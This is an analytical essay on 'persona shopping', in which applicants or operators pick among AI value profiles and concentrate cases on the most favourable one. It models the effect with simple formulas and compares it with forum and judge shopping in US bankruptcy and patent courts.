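# Persona shopping: how choosing among AI value profiles can undo a deliberately assigned diversity

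## Assigned value profiles, and what it means to shop for a decision-maker

Persona shopping is choosing among AI profiles, models or deployments to get a favourable decision. The name is modelled on forum shopping, the legal term for picking the court most likely to rule in your favour. Some researchers want AI systems to reflect the spread of human values instead of one averaged set, and one way to do that is to give different copies of an AI different, stable priorities. That spread could be lost if the people affected by the copies' decisions can pick the copy that suits them.

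Suppose 100 human officials review a claim for a disability benefit in which the medical evidence is strong but one form arrived late. Sixty would grant the claim and 40 would refuse it. None of them has misread the rules, but they disagree about how much a missed deadline should count against a clear need. An agency that hands such claims to an AI could set it up in at least three ways.

The AI could grant every claim of this kind, because most officials would, but then the agency's decisions would no longer reflect the view of the 40 officials who would refuse. It could instead grant each claim with a probability of 60%, which keeps the proportions but decides every case partly by chance. Or the agency could run several versions of the AI, each with its own value profile, which is a stable set of priorities that determines how an AI decides cases on which reasonable people differ. If five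 profiles each handled a fifth of the claims, three might put need first and two might put the deadline first. Across the agency, 60% of such claims would succeed, and each profile would decide them consistently. Assigned diversity is a spread of profiles like this one, which a designer creates deliberately and in chosen proportions.

### Matching the spread of human answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the aim of keeping the 60:40 split a name, distributional pluralism. A model has this property, relative to some population, if it is as likely to give each answer to a question as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works in and around the field, write the condition as

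$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *g* is the reference group of people. *P_M* is how often the model gives that answer, and *P_H* is how often people in the group do. In the benefit case, *x* is the file, *g* is the agency's officials, and *P_H* for "grant" is 0.6. An AI that always grants has a *P_M* of 1, which differs from *P_H* by 0.4. The coin and the five profiles both match 0.6 exactly, so the formula gives the same result for both.

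The choice of *g* matters. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%. Similarly, an AI could match the agency's national grant rate while reversing the rates of a lenient regional office and a strict one. The human frequencies are also estimates from limited observations, and finer groups have fewer people behind each estimate.

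Models can learn to match roughly how often people give each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small open model on part of a set of 1,506 questions from US opinion surveys. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale of options to turn the model's distribution into the public's. The average distance was 0.22 before training, and 0.13 afterwards on questions that Jo had held back. Success on new topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. Because this model had only one billion parameters and was answering survey questions, the result is weak evidence of how well a large current model would reproduce officials' judgments on real claims.

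Steerable pluralism is a different aim. A steerable model can faithfully take on a perspective that someone asks it to adopt. Sorensen and colleagues treat the perspective as an extra input: given a question *x* and an attribute *a*, which might be a culture, a political outlook or a single value, the model must produce an answer consistent with *a*. Nothing in this definition fixes how often anyone asks for each *a*. (They also describe Overton pluralism, in which a model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. That suits advice better than a benefit claim, which needs one answer.)

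The two aims can share the same machinery. A designer who wants assigned diversity could take a steerable model, write five versions of *a*, and send a fifth of the claims to each. The agency's overall grant rate is then a weighted sum over the profiles:

$$P_M(\text{grant} \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, P_k(\text{grant} \mid x)$$

The weight *w_k* is the share of cases that goes to profile *k*. Each *P_k* is 1 or 0 because a stable profile always decides this claim the same way. With equal weights of 0.2, the three profiles that grant the claim add up to 0.6. Persona shopping changes the weights but leaves every *P_k* as the designer built it.

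In current products, the customer usually steers the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, states that users and developers can steer tone, depth, format and even point of view within safety limits. A different factual stance requires an explicit instruction. This is a merit for anyone who wants a model to fit its user, but it means that a designer who wants fixed proportions of value profiles doesn't control them.

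### Treating like cases alike

The weighted coin matches the officials perfectly, but most claimants would still find it outrageous. Two neighbours with identical files would get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and nobody could explain why to the one who lost. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a study of how human and algorithmic annotators apply principles to AI outputs, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's principle that similar cases demand similar treatment. On this view, discretion ought to produce consistency. *(De)Noise* (2024), an experimental study of aids for human decision-makers, notes that research on organisations counts consistency as part of procedural justice, the fairness of the decision-making process. Credit-rating and insurance firms also expect their professionals to reach similar decisions on the same file.

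Sorensen and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the randomness in distributional pluralism is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A decision about somebody's income looks like such a case.

Stable profiles are a partial answer. If the agency sends each file to a profile at random, the two neighbours still get different answers 48% of the time, as with the coin. This inequality between profiles is much like that between human officials. But a profile that refuses a late form refuses every late form in the same circumstances, so the agency can state a reason for the refusal and the claimant can contest it. Someone with two similar claims before the same profile also gets the same treatment on both. If the agency also uses fixed assignment, a rule under which the same case, applicant or operator always gets the same profile, resubmitting the claim changes nothing.

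Research on human judges separates the same two kinds of consistency. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. They trained a separate machine-learning model on each magistrate's decisions and compared outcomes in similar cases to test whether the judges were consistent with themselves and with one another. A judge can be self-consistent yet decide differently from other judges, which amounts to having a stable value profile.

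A related idea comes from work on prediction models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports Creel and Hellman's suggestion that each decision-maker should pick one of these models at random, so that the same people are not refused everywhere. As with assigned profiles, the random choice is among models rather than individual decisions, but these models need not embody different values.

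A drawback of stable profiles is that they make it worth some effort to choose the decision-maker. Under the coin, every route into the agency offers the same 60% chance, and the only trick available is the re-draw, which means abandoning a case and resubmitting it to get a new random decision. Once profiles differ in a stable way, anyone who learns which profile puts need first can predict the result of going to it.

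### What a profile attaches to, and who picks it

"Different profiles" can mean several arrangements, depending on what the designer ties the profile to.

| The profile belongs to | What stays constant | What would have to change to reach another profile |
|---|---|---|
| An instance (one running copy of the AI) | Every decision by that copy | The copy that receives the file, for example through a new session |
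| A user | Every decision for that account | The account, or the details that determine its profile |
| An operator | Every decision in that deployment | The business the applicant approaches, or the operator's own model or settings |
| A case | Every reading of the same file | The file, for example through rewording, if the system then treats it as new |

An operator is a business or institution that deploys an AI model to serve or judge others. An applicant is a person whose request, claim or application an AI decides or helps decide. These terms only partly match the ones developers use. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes operators, who typically build products on the model, from users, who talk to it. An applicant may be neither. When an agency runs claims through an automated pipeline, the agency gives the model its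 instructions, and the claimant never talks to the model and appears only as a document in its input.

Different parties can hold the power to choose. An insurer that can select its claims model may prefer a strict one, while an applicant who can select will prefer a lenient one. Two companies signing a contract might choose jointly, agreeing in advance on the AI that will settle their disputes. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) supports something like this joint choice, concluding that the only realistic remedy for judge shopping may be to let both parties do some of it.

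A persona is the character an AI presents, and it may or may not come with a different value profile. Anthropic lets operators give Claude a persona. A bank could give its assistant a name and a cheerful manner without changing any loan decisions, and a user who switched from the cheerful assistant to a solemn one would then get the same decision. Persona shopping benefits the user only when the choice of persona, model or deployment also changes the decision.

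### Forum shopping, judge shopping and forum selling

The legal terms are worth keeping apart, because each has its own counterpart in AI.

Forum shopping means bringing a case in a particular court because it is likely to favour you. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) explains how ordinary this can be. A nonprofit with members across the country that objects to a federal regulation may be able to sue wherever an affected member lives, and it can look for a court that has already interpreted the law in its favour. The AI equivalent is choosing among separate systems. A job-seeker might apply first to employers whose screening model is reputed to tolerate gaps in a CV. An employer might test three vendors' models on last year's applications and buy the one that rejects the most.

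Judge shopping is arranging for a case to reach a particular judge. Most of the 94 federal district courts in the United States use plans that select judges at random, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). Some plans, however, send a case to a judge in the geographic division where the plaintiff files it, so filing in a division with only one judge selects that judge. Patent owners have filed in Waco, Texas, for this reason. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* adds that plaintiffs look for favourable procedures as well as sympathetic views. The AI counterpart is reaching a particular profile within a single system, perhaps by opening a second account or describing oneself differently. A profile could likewise attract applicants by requiring less proof, even if its underlying priorities were ordinary.

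In forum selling, a court changes its practices to attract the parties who choose where to file. Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases, for prestige, local benefits or re-election. Plaintiffs choose the court, so these judges have a reason to favour plaintiffs. Judges in the Eastern District of Texas changed practices such as case assignment, transfer and summary judgment, and in 2014 the district received more than a quarter of all US patent infringement suits. Forum selling requires only a few such judges, because plaintiffs take their cases to them.

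*Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025) tries to explain why federal judges would want the extra work when they have life tenure and fixed salaries. An AI vendor would have an obvious reason to compete, since more customers usually mean more revenue. That pressure would push profiles towards what operators like if operators choose, or towards leniency if applicants choose.

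The analogy is weaker when it comes to remedies. The Congressional Research Service lists removal from state to federal court and objections to venue or jurisdiction among the remedies for a defendant who dislikes the plaintiff's choice of court. An applicant whose file goes to a model the operator selected may have nothing comparable, and may not even know that the operator made a choice.

### How far the threat is documented

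Persona shopping is an inference. No study of it under that name seems to exist, and no AI laboratory is publicly known to assign value profiles in chosen proportions. As of August 2026, McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that publish a stand-alone document of values for use in training. Anthropic wrote its document for all its mainline, general-access models, though some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each laboratory should build many AIs on many such documents, and presents this as a change from current practice. A laboratory could, however, assign profiles without announcing it.

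Nobody is known to have deliberately assigned diverse value profiles to AI models, so there are no observations of applicants or operators undoing such an assignment. The case for concern therefore rests on what litigants and judges have done in courts, and on measured differences between AI models. But customers can already choose between companies whose stated values differ. McMullan and Frazier point out that OpenAI's document allows models some white lies, while Anthropic's forbids them almost entirely.

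## How free choice moves cases to one profile: a worked example

An invented example shows how much a free choice of profile could change. Suppose an agency uses five AI profiles to score the merit of applications from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. The profiles all give an application the same score but have pass marks of 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. The strictest approves 30% of applications and the most lenient approves 70%. If the agency sends a fifth of the cases to each profile at random, it approves 50% on average.

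Applications that score above 70 succeed with every profile, and those that score below 30 fail with all of them. The choice of profile matters only for the 40% in between, the contested cases. Under equal assignment, a contested application's chance of success rises with its score. The chance is 20% for scores between 30 and 40, then 40%, 60% and 80% in the next three ten-point bands.

### Diversity on offer and diversity in use

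If every applicant chooses the same profile, the agency still offers five, but the other four are never used. Diversity on offer is the range of profiles available, and diversity in use is how cases divide among them. Media researchers draw a similar distinction. *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (Napoli, 2011) argued that with so many outlets available, policymakers should worry less about which sources exist and more about what audiences consume.

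The effective number of profiles measures diversity in use. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of cases:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

Here *w_k* is again the share of cases that goes to profile *k*. Five equal shares give 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5, and one profile handling every case gives 1. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised the measure in the late 1970s to count parties. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains that a value of 4.14 means a party system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 equal parties. Researchers calculate it once for votes and once for seats, and the gap between the two shows how much fragmentation the electoral system removes. The gap between profiles on offer and profiles in use could similarly show how much diversity users' choices remove from an AI system.

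Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and downloads open AI models, notes that this index emphasises the market leaders, while the Gini coefficient measures equality across all participants. The index suits persona shopping because the worry is that one profile will take nearly all the cases.

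The effective number doesn't measure how much the profiles differ. Five equally used profiles with pass marks between 49 and 51 would also give 5, although they would disagree about only 2% of applications. Trinity College Dublin also warns that party systems with anything from three parties to 23 can produce the same value of 3.00. Anyone who reports the number for AI profiles should therefore report the shares as well.

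In public libraries of AI models, use can be concentrated in a small fraction of the models on offer. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of the 714,018 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, accounted for 80% of downloads, which implies an effective number of models of at most about 390. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the public applications and demos that people build on the site. Among models linked to at least one such application, the top tenth have 79.8% of the links. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* points out that old software keeps fetching outdated models that nobody meaningfully uses. A popular model may also just be better or cheaper to run, so these figures are not evidence that people chose models for their values.

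### When applicants or operators choose

The table gives the share of cases that reaches each profile in the example under seven arrangements.

| Who or what sets the shares | Pass mark 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Approved | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer, equally | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 5 |
| All applicants | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Operators who want strictness | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 1 |
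| Half the applicants; the designer for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Applicants with imperfect information | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 23.4% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 2.1 |
| Slow drift, after five rounds | 0.8% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 26.8% | 58.0% | 63.8% | 2.4 |
| Half want strictness, half want leniency | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |

If every applicant can choose a profile and knows the pass marks, they all go to the most lenient one. If operators choose instead and want strictness, they send every case to the strictest. The effective number of profiles is 1 either way, but every contested application succeeds when applicants choose and fails when operators do.

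Under free choice, the most extreme profile on offer determines the result. Suppose the designer adds a sixth profile with a pass mark of 20. The approval rate would then rise from 50% to 55% under equal assignment, and from 70% to 80% if applicants chose freely. Similarly, the forum selling that Klerman and Reilly describe needs only a few willing judges, and large US bankruptcies have gathered in a handful of courts.

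Not everyone has to shop. If half the applicants do and the agency assigns the rest equally, the most lenient profile gets 50% + 10% of the cases and each of the others gets 10%. The agency then approves 60%, and the effective number is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5. More generally, if a fraction *s* of applicants shop, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 0.5 + 0.2s, \qquad N = \frac{5}{1 + 4s^2}$$

When one applicant in ten shops, the agency approves 52% and the effective number is still 4.8, so someone watching only that number would notice little. But shopping is already unfair. If two people's applications both score 45, the one who shops is certain to be approved and the one who doesn't has a 40% chance.

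Applicants will rarely know the pass marks exactly. A common way to model imperfect information, the logit rule, makes each option's share grow exponentially with its appeal:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{10 a_k}}{\sum_j e^{10 a_j}}$$

Here *a_k* is the approval rate of profile *k*, from 0.3 to 0.7. The constant 10 represents how well applicants can tell the profiles apart and how much they care about the difference. With a constant of 0, applicants would spread themselves evenly, and with a very large one they would all choose the most lenient profile. At 10, each profile gets about 2.7 times as many cases as the next stricter one, and the agency approves about 64.5% of cases. A constant of 5 gives 59% approval and an effective number of 3.5 profiles, while 20 gives 68% and 1.3.

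*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rule to model how people choose among AI systems. It bases the rule's settings on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared the outputs of four systems and selected one. In the paper's simplified version with two models, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices corresponds to people picking the politically closer model about 55% to 60% of the time. The example here assumes a much stronger preference, since a constant of 10 means an applicant picks the more lenient of two neighbouring profiles 73% of the time. People with an income at stake may choose more carefully than participants in an experiment, but that is a guess.

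The effective number can also understate how much shopping changes outcomes. Suppose applicants in contested cases know their own scores and pick at random among the profiles that would approve them. An applicant with a score of 65 can choose among four profiles, while one with a score of 35 has only one. Four profiles stay in use for these cases, and their effective number is 2.7. Yet every contested application succeeds, as it would if everyone used the most lenient profile.

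### Asking again

An applicant who knows nothing about the profiles can still get around random assignment by resubmitting. Three of the five profiles approve an application that scores 55, so one random draw gives it a 60% chance of approval. If the applicant can withdraw after a refusal and resubmit, and each submission gets an independent draw, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Up to three attempts therefore raise the chance of approval to 93.6%, compared with 60% under fixed assignment.

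If every applicant made up to three attempts, the agency would approve 62% of applications. Weaker contested cases would gain a lot. For example, an application scoring 35 would go from a 20% chance of approval to 49%. With unlimited attempts, the approval rate would approach 70%, the rate under full choice.

With re-drawing, each profile still reads a fifth of all submissions, so an effective number based on those readings stays at 5. The agency would notice the problem only if it linked each resubmission to the original file or compared its final approval rate with the planned 50%.

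### Slow drift

Cases can also move to one profile without anyone studying the differences. Satisfied applicants may come back or tell their friends, while people whom a profile has refused try another one. Suppose that in each round a profile's share grows in proportion to its approval rate:

$$w_k(t+1) = \frac{w_k(t)\, a_k}{\sum_j w_j(t)\, a_j}$$

Evolutionary game theorists call this kind of rule a replicator dynamic. From equal shares, one round changes little: the most lenient profile rises from 20% to 28%, and the agency approves 54%. But the advantage compounds. After *t* rounds the shares are proportional to the approval rates raised to the power *t*, so after five rounds the most lenient profile holds

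$$\frac{7^5}{3^5 + 4^5 + 5^5 + 6^5 + 7^5} = \frac{16{,}807}{28{,}975} \approx 58\%$$

By then the strictest profile has less than 1% of the cases. After ten rounds the most lenient one has 80%, and the effective number of profiles is 1.5.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of drift with strategies written by AI models. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant from one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini), instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited, which made six possible setups. The assistants played games in which the choice with the highest payoff for each player hurts the group. After each generation of play, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's setup. Higher payoffs made copying only modestly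 more likely, since users copied a peer with an equal payoff half the time and a peer with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time.

After 2,000 generations in groups of 64, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini had 65% of users in one game and 80% in another. In a third game, no setup had more than 38%. The average shares in the three games are equivalent to about 2.2, 1.5 and 3.8 equally popular setups out of six. Group size also mattered. In groups of four, no setup had more than 43% in any game. The simulation supports the idea that mild imitation can concentrate a population over time, but it is weak evidence about applicants because its payoffs came from games against other assistants, and Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and switching costs.

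### When choosers want different things

If operators who want strictness choose the profile in half the cases, and applicants who want leniency choose it in the other half, the strictest and most lenient profiles each get half the cases and the three middle profiles get none. The agency still approves 50% of cases, as the designer intended.

Individual applicants' chances change a lot, though the average doesn't show it. Someone with a score of 35 used to have a 20% chance of approval, and someone with a score of 65 had an 80% chance. Now every contested application has a 50% chance, whatever its merit. The original chances may have matched how often human officials would approve each applicant, but the new ones don't.

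The profiles might also change to suit the people who choose them. Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users with different politics choosing among four AI models, each of which then learned from its own users' feedback. Small differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. This divergence largely disappeared when every model learned from the same pooled feedback. The researchers also trained pairs of identical real models on synthetic feedback that was 90% Democratic for one copy and 90% Republican for the other. The copies then gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties strongly disagree, depending on the model family. The 90:10 split was deliberately extreme, and the researchers don't claim that AI markets must divide this way.

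Here choice increases diversity, but users, not the designer, determine the proportions. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean and Curmei, 2022) gives a more hopeful account of the same loop. In its mathematical model, people shift towards whichever service makes fewer errors for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement that is best for users as a whole is stable, and having several services leads to better outcomes than having one. That is reassuring for services such as recommendations, where users want accuracy, but an applicant wants an approval even if it is a mistake.

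Applicants can defeat an assignment without concentrating on one profile. Suppose each of five profiles judges a different quality, such as need or work history, and approves the half of applicants who score highest on it. An applicant who can choose a profile is rejected only if they score in the bottom half on all five qualities. If the scores are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the agency would approve about 97% of applicants. If applicants with several suitable profiles chose evenly among them, the effective number of profiles would still be 5.

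### The four conditions for collapse

Cases move to a single profile when the profiles differ, choosers can see the differences, they want the same thing, and switching is easy. The legal literature tends to name fewer conditions. *Forum shopping*, an article on Italian practice by Castelli, Arzini and Stancampiano for the International Bar Association, lists two: a case can go to more than one court, and the courts differ enough for one to seem more advantageous. Lawyers can perhaps take the rest for granted, because a plaintiff generally wants to win and can hire someone who knows the local courts. With AI profiles, any of the four conditions could fail.

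The less the profiles differ, the less anyone can gain by choosing among them. With pass marks between 49 and 51, full choice by applicants would raise approvals only from 50% to 51%. The gain also depends on how much applicants know, as the different constants in the logit rule show. Keeping the pass marks secret would make shopping harder, but applicants could still work them out by comparing results, and secrecy would not stop re-drawing.

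Whether choosers want the same profile depends on how the profiles differ. Economists call a difference vertical if everyone ranks the options in the same order, and horizontal if people's rankings differ. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found signs of both in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many AI models. For applicants, leniency is a vertical difference. Tone or political outlook is more likely to be a horizontal difference, in which case people will spread out across profiles.

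The evidence on switching comes from people who use chat assistants or build software, and it is mixed. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more assistants, which suggests that trying another one is easy. Fradkin likewise found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that people who change providers lose their chat history and the personalisation built on it. It also cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models processed roughly 80% of the text although open models reached about 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so users there may pay the higher price more for reliability than because switching is hard.

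Habit may slow a collapse without preventing it. Törnberg and colleagues drew on an experiment in which 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. They converted this into a bonus for the previous choice, equal to ln(3 × 0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 1.99 on the scale of the logit rule. Adding the same bonus to the five-profile example, from an equal start, lowers approvals after one choice from 64.5% to 62.5%. But if applicants keep choosing, approvals eventually settle at about 67.5% and the effective number at 1.5. This is more concentrated than with no habit, because applicants who have reached the most lenient profile seldom leave it by mistake.

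Someone claiming a benefit may have only one agency to go to, so they could switch only by reaching a different profile within that agency. The agency could make switching difficult by keeping assignments fixed, or make it less rewarding by having a panel of profiles decide.

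## The case against letting parties choose: the record of judge shopping in US courts

A company that files for Chapter 11, the US procedure for restructuring a business's debts while it keeps operating, can usually choose the court and sometimes the judge, but its creditors, its employees and the people it has injured cannot. The law professor Lynn LoPucki (2015) argues in *Venue Reform Can Save Companies* that one side in litigation should not pick the court. Over the previous ten years, 209 of the 317 large public companies that filed for Chapter 11 did so in Wilmington, Delaware, or New York City, and 186 of those 209 had their headquarters somewhere else.

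Opponents of forum shopping also argue that letting a party choose the judge gives judges a reason to favour that party. Their evidence comes mainly from large bankruptcies and patent suits, where filers have moved from court to court for decades to get the judges they prefer.

### From a mailing address to a judge

The company first has to reach the right district. Under the bankruptcy venue statute, it can file where it has its headquarters or main assets, in its state of incorporation, or wherever an affiliate has already filed. The last option lets a large corporate group file in almost any district, because only one member needs a local connection. *False Venue Claims Signed Under Penalty of Perjury* (LoPucki, 2025) describes how to create that connection. The group forms a new company in the desired district, assigns some debt to it and puts it into bankruptcy. The other members can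 then file there too.

A company's connection to the court it chooses can be slight. When Multi-Color and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey in January 2026, they relied on a dormant affiliate that had opened bank accounts there about six weeks earlier. Wasson and Polinsky (2026), in *New Jersey bankruptcy court upholds debtor-chosen venue under Asset Based Approach*, report that Judge Michael Kaplan refused to dismiss or transfer the case. He held that the accounts were the affiliate's principal assets and that the venue statute is broad by design.

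After choosing a district, a company tries to reach a particular judge within it. *Purdue's Poison Pill* (Levitin, 2022) describes two main routes. Some bankruptcy courts use the address on the petition to assign the case to a geographical division, and companies have rented short-term or even virtual offices to reach a division with a single judge. Other courts send every large case to a panel of two or three judges. The panel in the Southern District of Texas, which includes Houston, had two, although Congress had authorised up to six bankruptcy judges for the district (*Let's End Bankruptcy Judge Shopping*, Credit Slips, 2023). A company can sometimes remove the remaining uncertainty by hiring a law firm that employs a relative of the judge it wants to avoid, because that judge then has to step aside.

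Plaintiffs in ordinary federal lawsuits have similar opportunities. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a count of 81 divisions, across 30 of the 94 federal districts, where one or two judges hear every case. A plaintiff who files in one of them has at least an even chance of getting the preferred judge.

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, seems to have planned months ahead to get its bankruptcy case before Judge Robert Drain. In March 2019 its general partner, a New York corporation, moved its official address from New York City to White Plains, a suburb where Drain was the only bankruptcy judge. Purdue filed 198 days later, just after the statute's 180-day period had passed. About an hour after the petition, and before the court's docket showed which judge had the case, Purdue's lawyers filed a motion with Drain's initials on it.

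Purdue said it wanted a court near its headquarters in Stamford, Connecticut. Levitin finds this hard to believe, since the drive to the bankruptcy court in Bridgeport, Connecticut, was just as short. Purdue more likely wanted Drain because he had approved a plan protecting third parties from creditors' lawsuits, while two judges in Manhattan had refused or limited such protection. Purdue needed that protection for its owners, the Sackler family. Drain approved Purdue's plan, but a federal district court later reversed his decision.

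Levitin accepts that one can defend Drain's rulings as a good-faith attempt to apply the law, but objects that Purdue's choice of judge cast doubt on the case however the judge behaved. Bloomberg Tax's *Bankruptcy Venue Shopping Breaks Perceptions of Judicial Fairness* likewise argues that people comply more readily with a legal system they regard as legitimate, and that letting one party pick the judge damages that legitimacy even if the judge considers only the evidence.

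Finally, a forum shopper needs confidence that the court will keep the case. In 2012 a New York judge transferred the bankruptcy of Patriot Coal to St. Louis, where the company had its headquarters. LoPucki found that from then until the end of 2021, courts transferred none of the 193 cases that large public companies had filed away from their head offices. He also found nine large cases in which the company's claim to be in the right court apparently conflicted with facts in its own petition. Eight of them went ahead in that court anyway.

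### How far the cases concentrated

In 2020, David Jones, a bankruptcy judge in Houston, received 39% of the bankruptcies that large public companies filed in the United States, according to Levitin's 2021 blog post on Credit Slips, *Judge Shopping in Bankruptcy*. Jones and two other judges, Marvin Isgur of Houston and Drain, together received 57%. The country had 375 bankruptcy judges. Levitin later put the three judges' share at 55%. The difference is probably due to a recount of a case or so, since the database Levitin used listed only 57 such filings for 2020, and each was worth almost two percentage points.

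With either figure, the effective number of judges was at most about six, even if every other judge had only a tiny share. Geography explains little of this concentration, because 45 of the 57 companies filed outside their home district. Some concentration would still have happened without shopping, since large companies cluster in a few cities.

Drain's caseload is better evidence about causes, because it covers periods before and after the shift. As one of several judges in Manhattan from 2004 to 2009, Drain received 18% of the large public company cases in the Southern District of New York. After Drain moved to White Plains, the share was 10% from 2010 to 2017, roughly what random assignment would have produced. From 2018 to 2020 it was 62%. Drain heard 29 large cases between 2008 and 2021, and only three involved companies headquartered in the two counties the White Plains court served.

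Companies could have chosen Drain in White Plains throughout those years, so the option alone was not enough to attract them. Lawyers who spoke anonymously to Levitin suggested that companies turned to Drain after his 2014 ruling made it cheaper to deal with secured lenders. They also suggested that two Manhattan judges had become less attractive because of their views on protecting third parties, and that three new ones had no track record. These explanations fit two of the conditions for collapse in the five-profile example, that the decision-makers differ and that the people choosing can see the differences.

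### How judges changed to attract cases

In the five-profile example, choice changes which profile handles a case but not the profiles themselves. But judges can change how they handle cases in response to the people choosing. T. John Ward, who became a federal judge in Marshall, Texas, in 1999, later said that he had sought out patent cases. Klerman and Reilly argue that Ward and others in the Eastern District of Texas attracted these cases by making procedure more favourable to patent owners, who choose where to sue.

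The table compares the district with other federal courts.

| Measure | Eastern District of Texas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patent cases ending in summary judgment, 2000 to mid-2015 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Patent cases reaching trial | 8% | 2.8% nationally |
| Average number of defendants in a patent case, 2010 | 13 | 3.5 to 3.9 in three other popular districts |
| Success rate of motions to move a patent case elsewhere, 1991–2010 | 34.5% | Over 50% in most major patent districts |
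| Success rate of motions to pause a case while the Patent Office re-examines the patent | About a third | Over half nationally |

Summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, matters most here. Defendants make most of the requests for it. Patent owners win over 60% of trials but only 29% of summary judgments, so a court that rarely grants summary judgment helps them. Some judges in the district required parties to ask permission before requesting it in patent cases, but not in other cases. Patent owners also benefited from suing many defendants together, because they could spread their costs across the defendants, who had to coordinate with each other.

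Klerman and Reilly concede that each practice might have an innocent explanation by itself. The district transferred a larger share of its patent cases than other courts did (6.8% against 4.5%), but they argue that it should have transferred many more, because most of those cases had no real connection to the district. Starting in December 2008, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ordered ten transfers over several years. The district's transfer rate still fell, from 9% before that date to 5% afterwards, although patent owners may also have stopped filing the cases with the weakest local connection.

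The district's share of national patent suits rose from 12% in 2011 to 23% in 2012, and reached 44% in the first half of 2015. The 2012 jump, unlike the later rise, is partly an effect of counting. Congress had just barred patent owners from suing unrelated defendants together, so one large suit became many small ones. In 2010 the district had only 10% of patent cases but 25% of the defendants.

The cases seem to have followed individual judges. In 2010 and most of 2011, 96% of the patent defendants in the district faced suits in Marshall or Tyler, where patent owners could be fairly sure of getting Ward or Leonard Davis. When Ward retired, filings moved to Davis, and later to Rodney Gilstrap once he had earned patent lawyers' confidence. Patent owners could file for a particular judge just by choosing from a drop-down menu. According to Gugliuzza and Anderson, Gilstrap received 1,686 patent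 cases in 2015.

In 2017 the Supreme Court narrowed the rules on where patent owners could sue, and the Eastern District's share fell to about 10%. Many of the cases moved to Waco, in the Western District of Texas, where Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only federal judge in 2018 and began inviting patent cases at conferences and other legal events. Waco had received five patent cases in the two years before he became a judge there. In his first three years it received more than 2,000, nearly a quarter of the national total. In 2022 the district began distributing new patent cases filed in Waco among its judges.

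Most patent cases settle, and fast schedules and a reluctance to transfer cases give the plaintiff leverage in the negotiations. Patent owners are unlikely to have gone to Waco for a guaranteed verdict, since they won only 11 of Judge Albright's first 21 jury trials.

Forum selling needs only a few willing judges, and Klerman and Reilly add that judge shopping makes their colleagues less likely to object. A judge in the Eastern District who disliked patent cases could accept rules designed to attract them, because the cases would go to other judges.

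Gugliuzza and Anderson add that a judge might also want the work because it is intellectually interesting or could help with a career after leaving the bench. Not all judges compete for cases, though. Delaware's chief judge ordered plaintiffs to reveal who was paying for their lawsuits, and new patent cases there fell by over 30% in the next five months.

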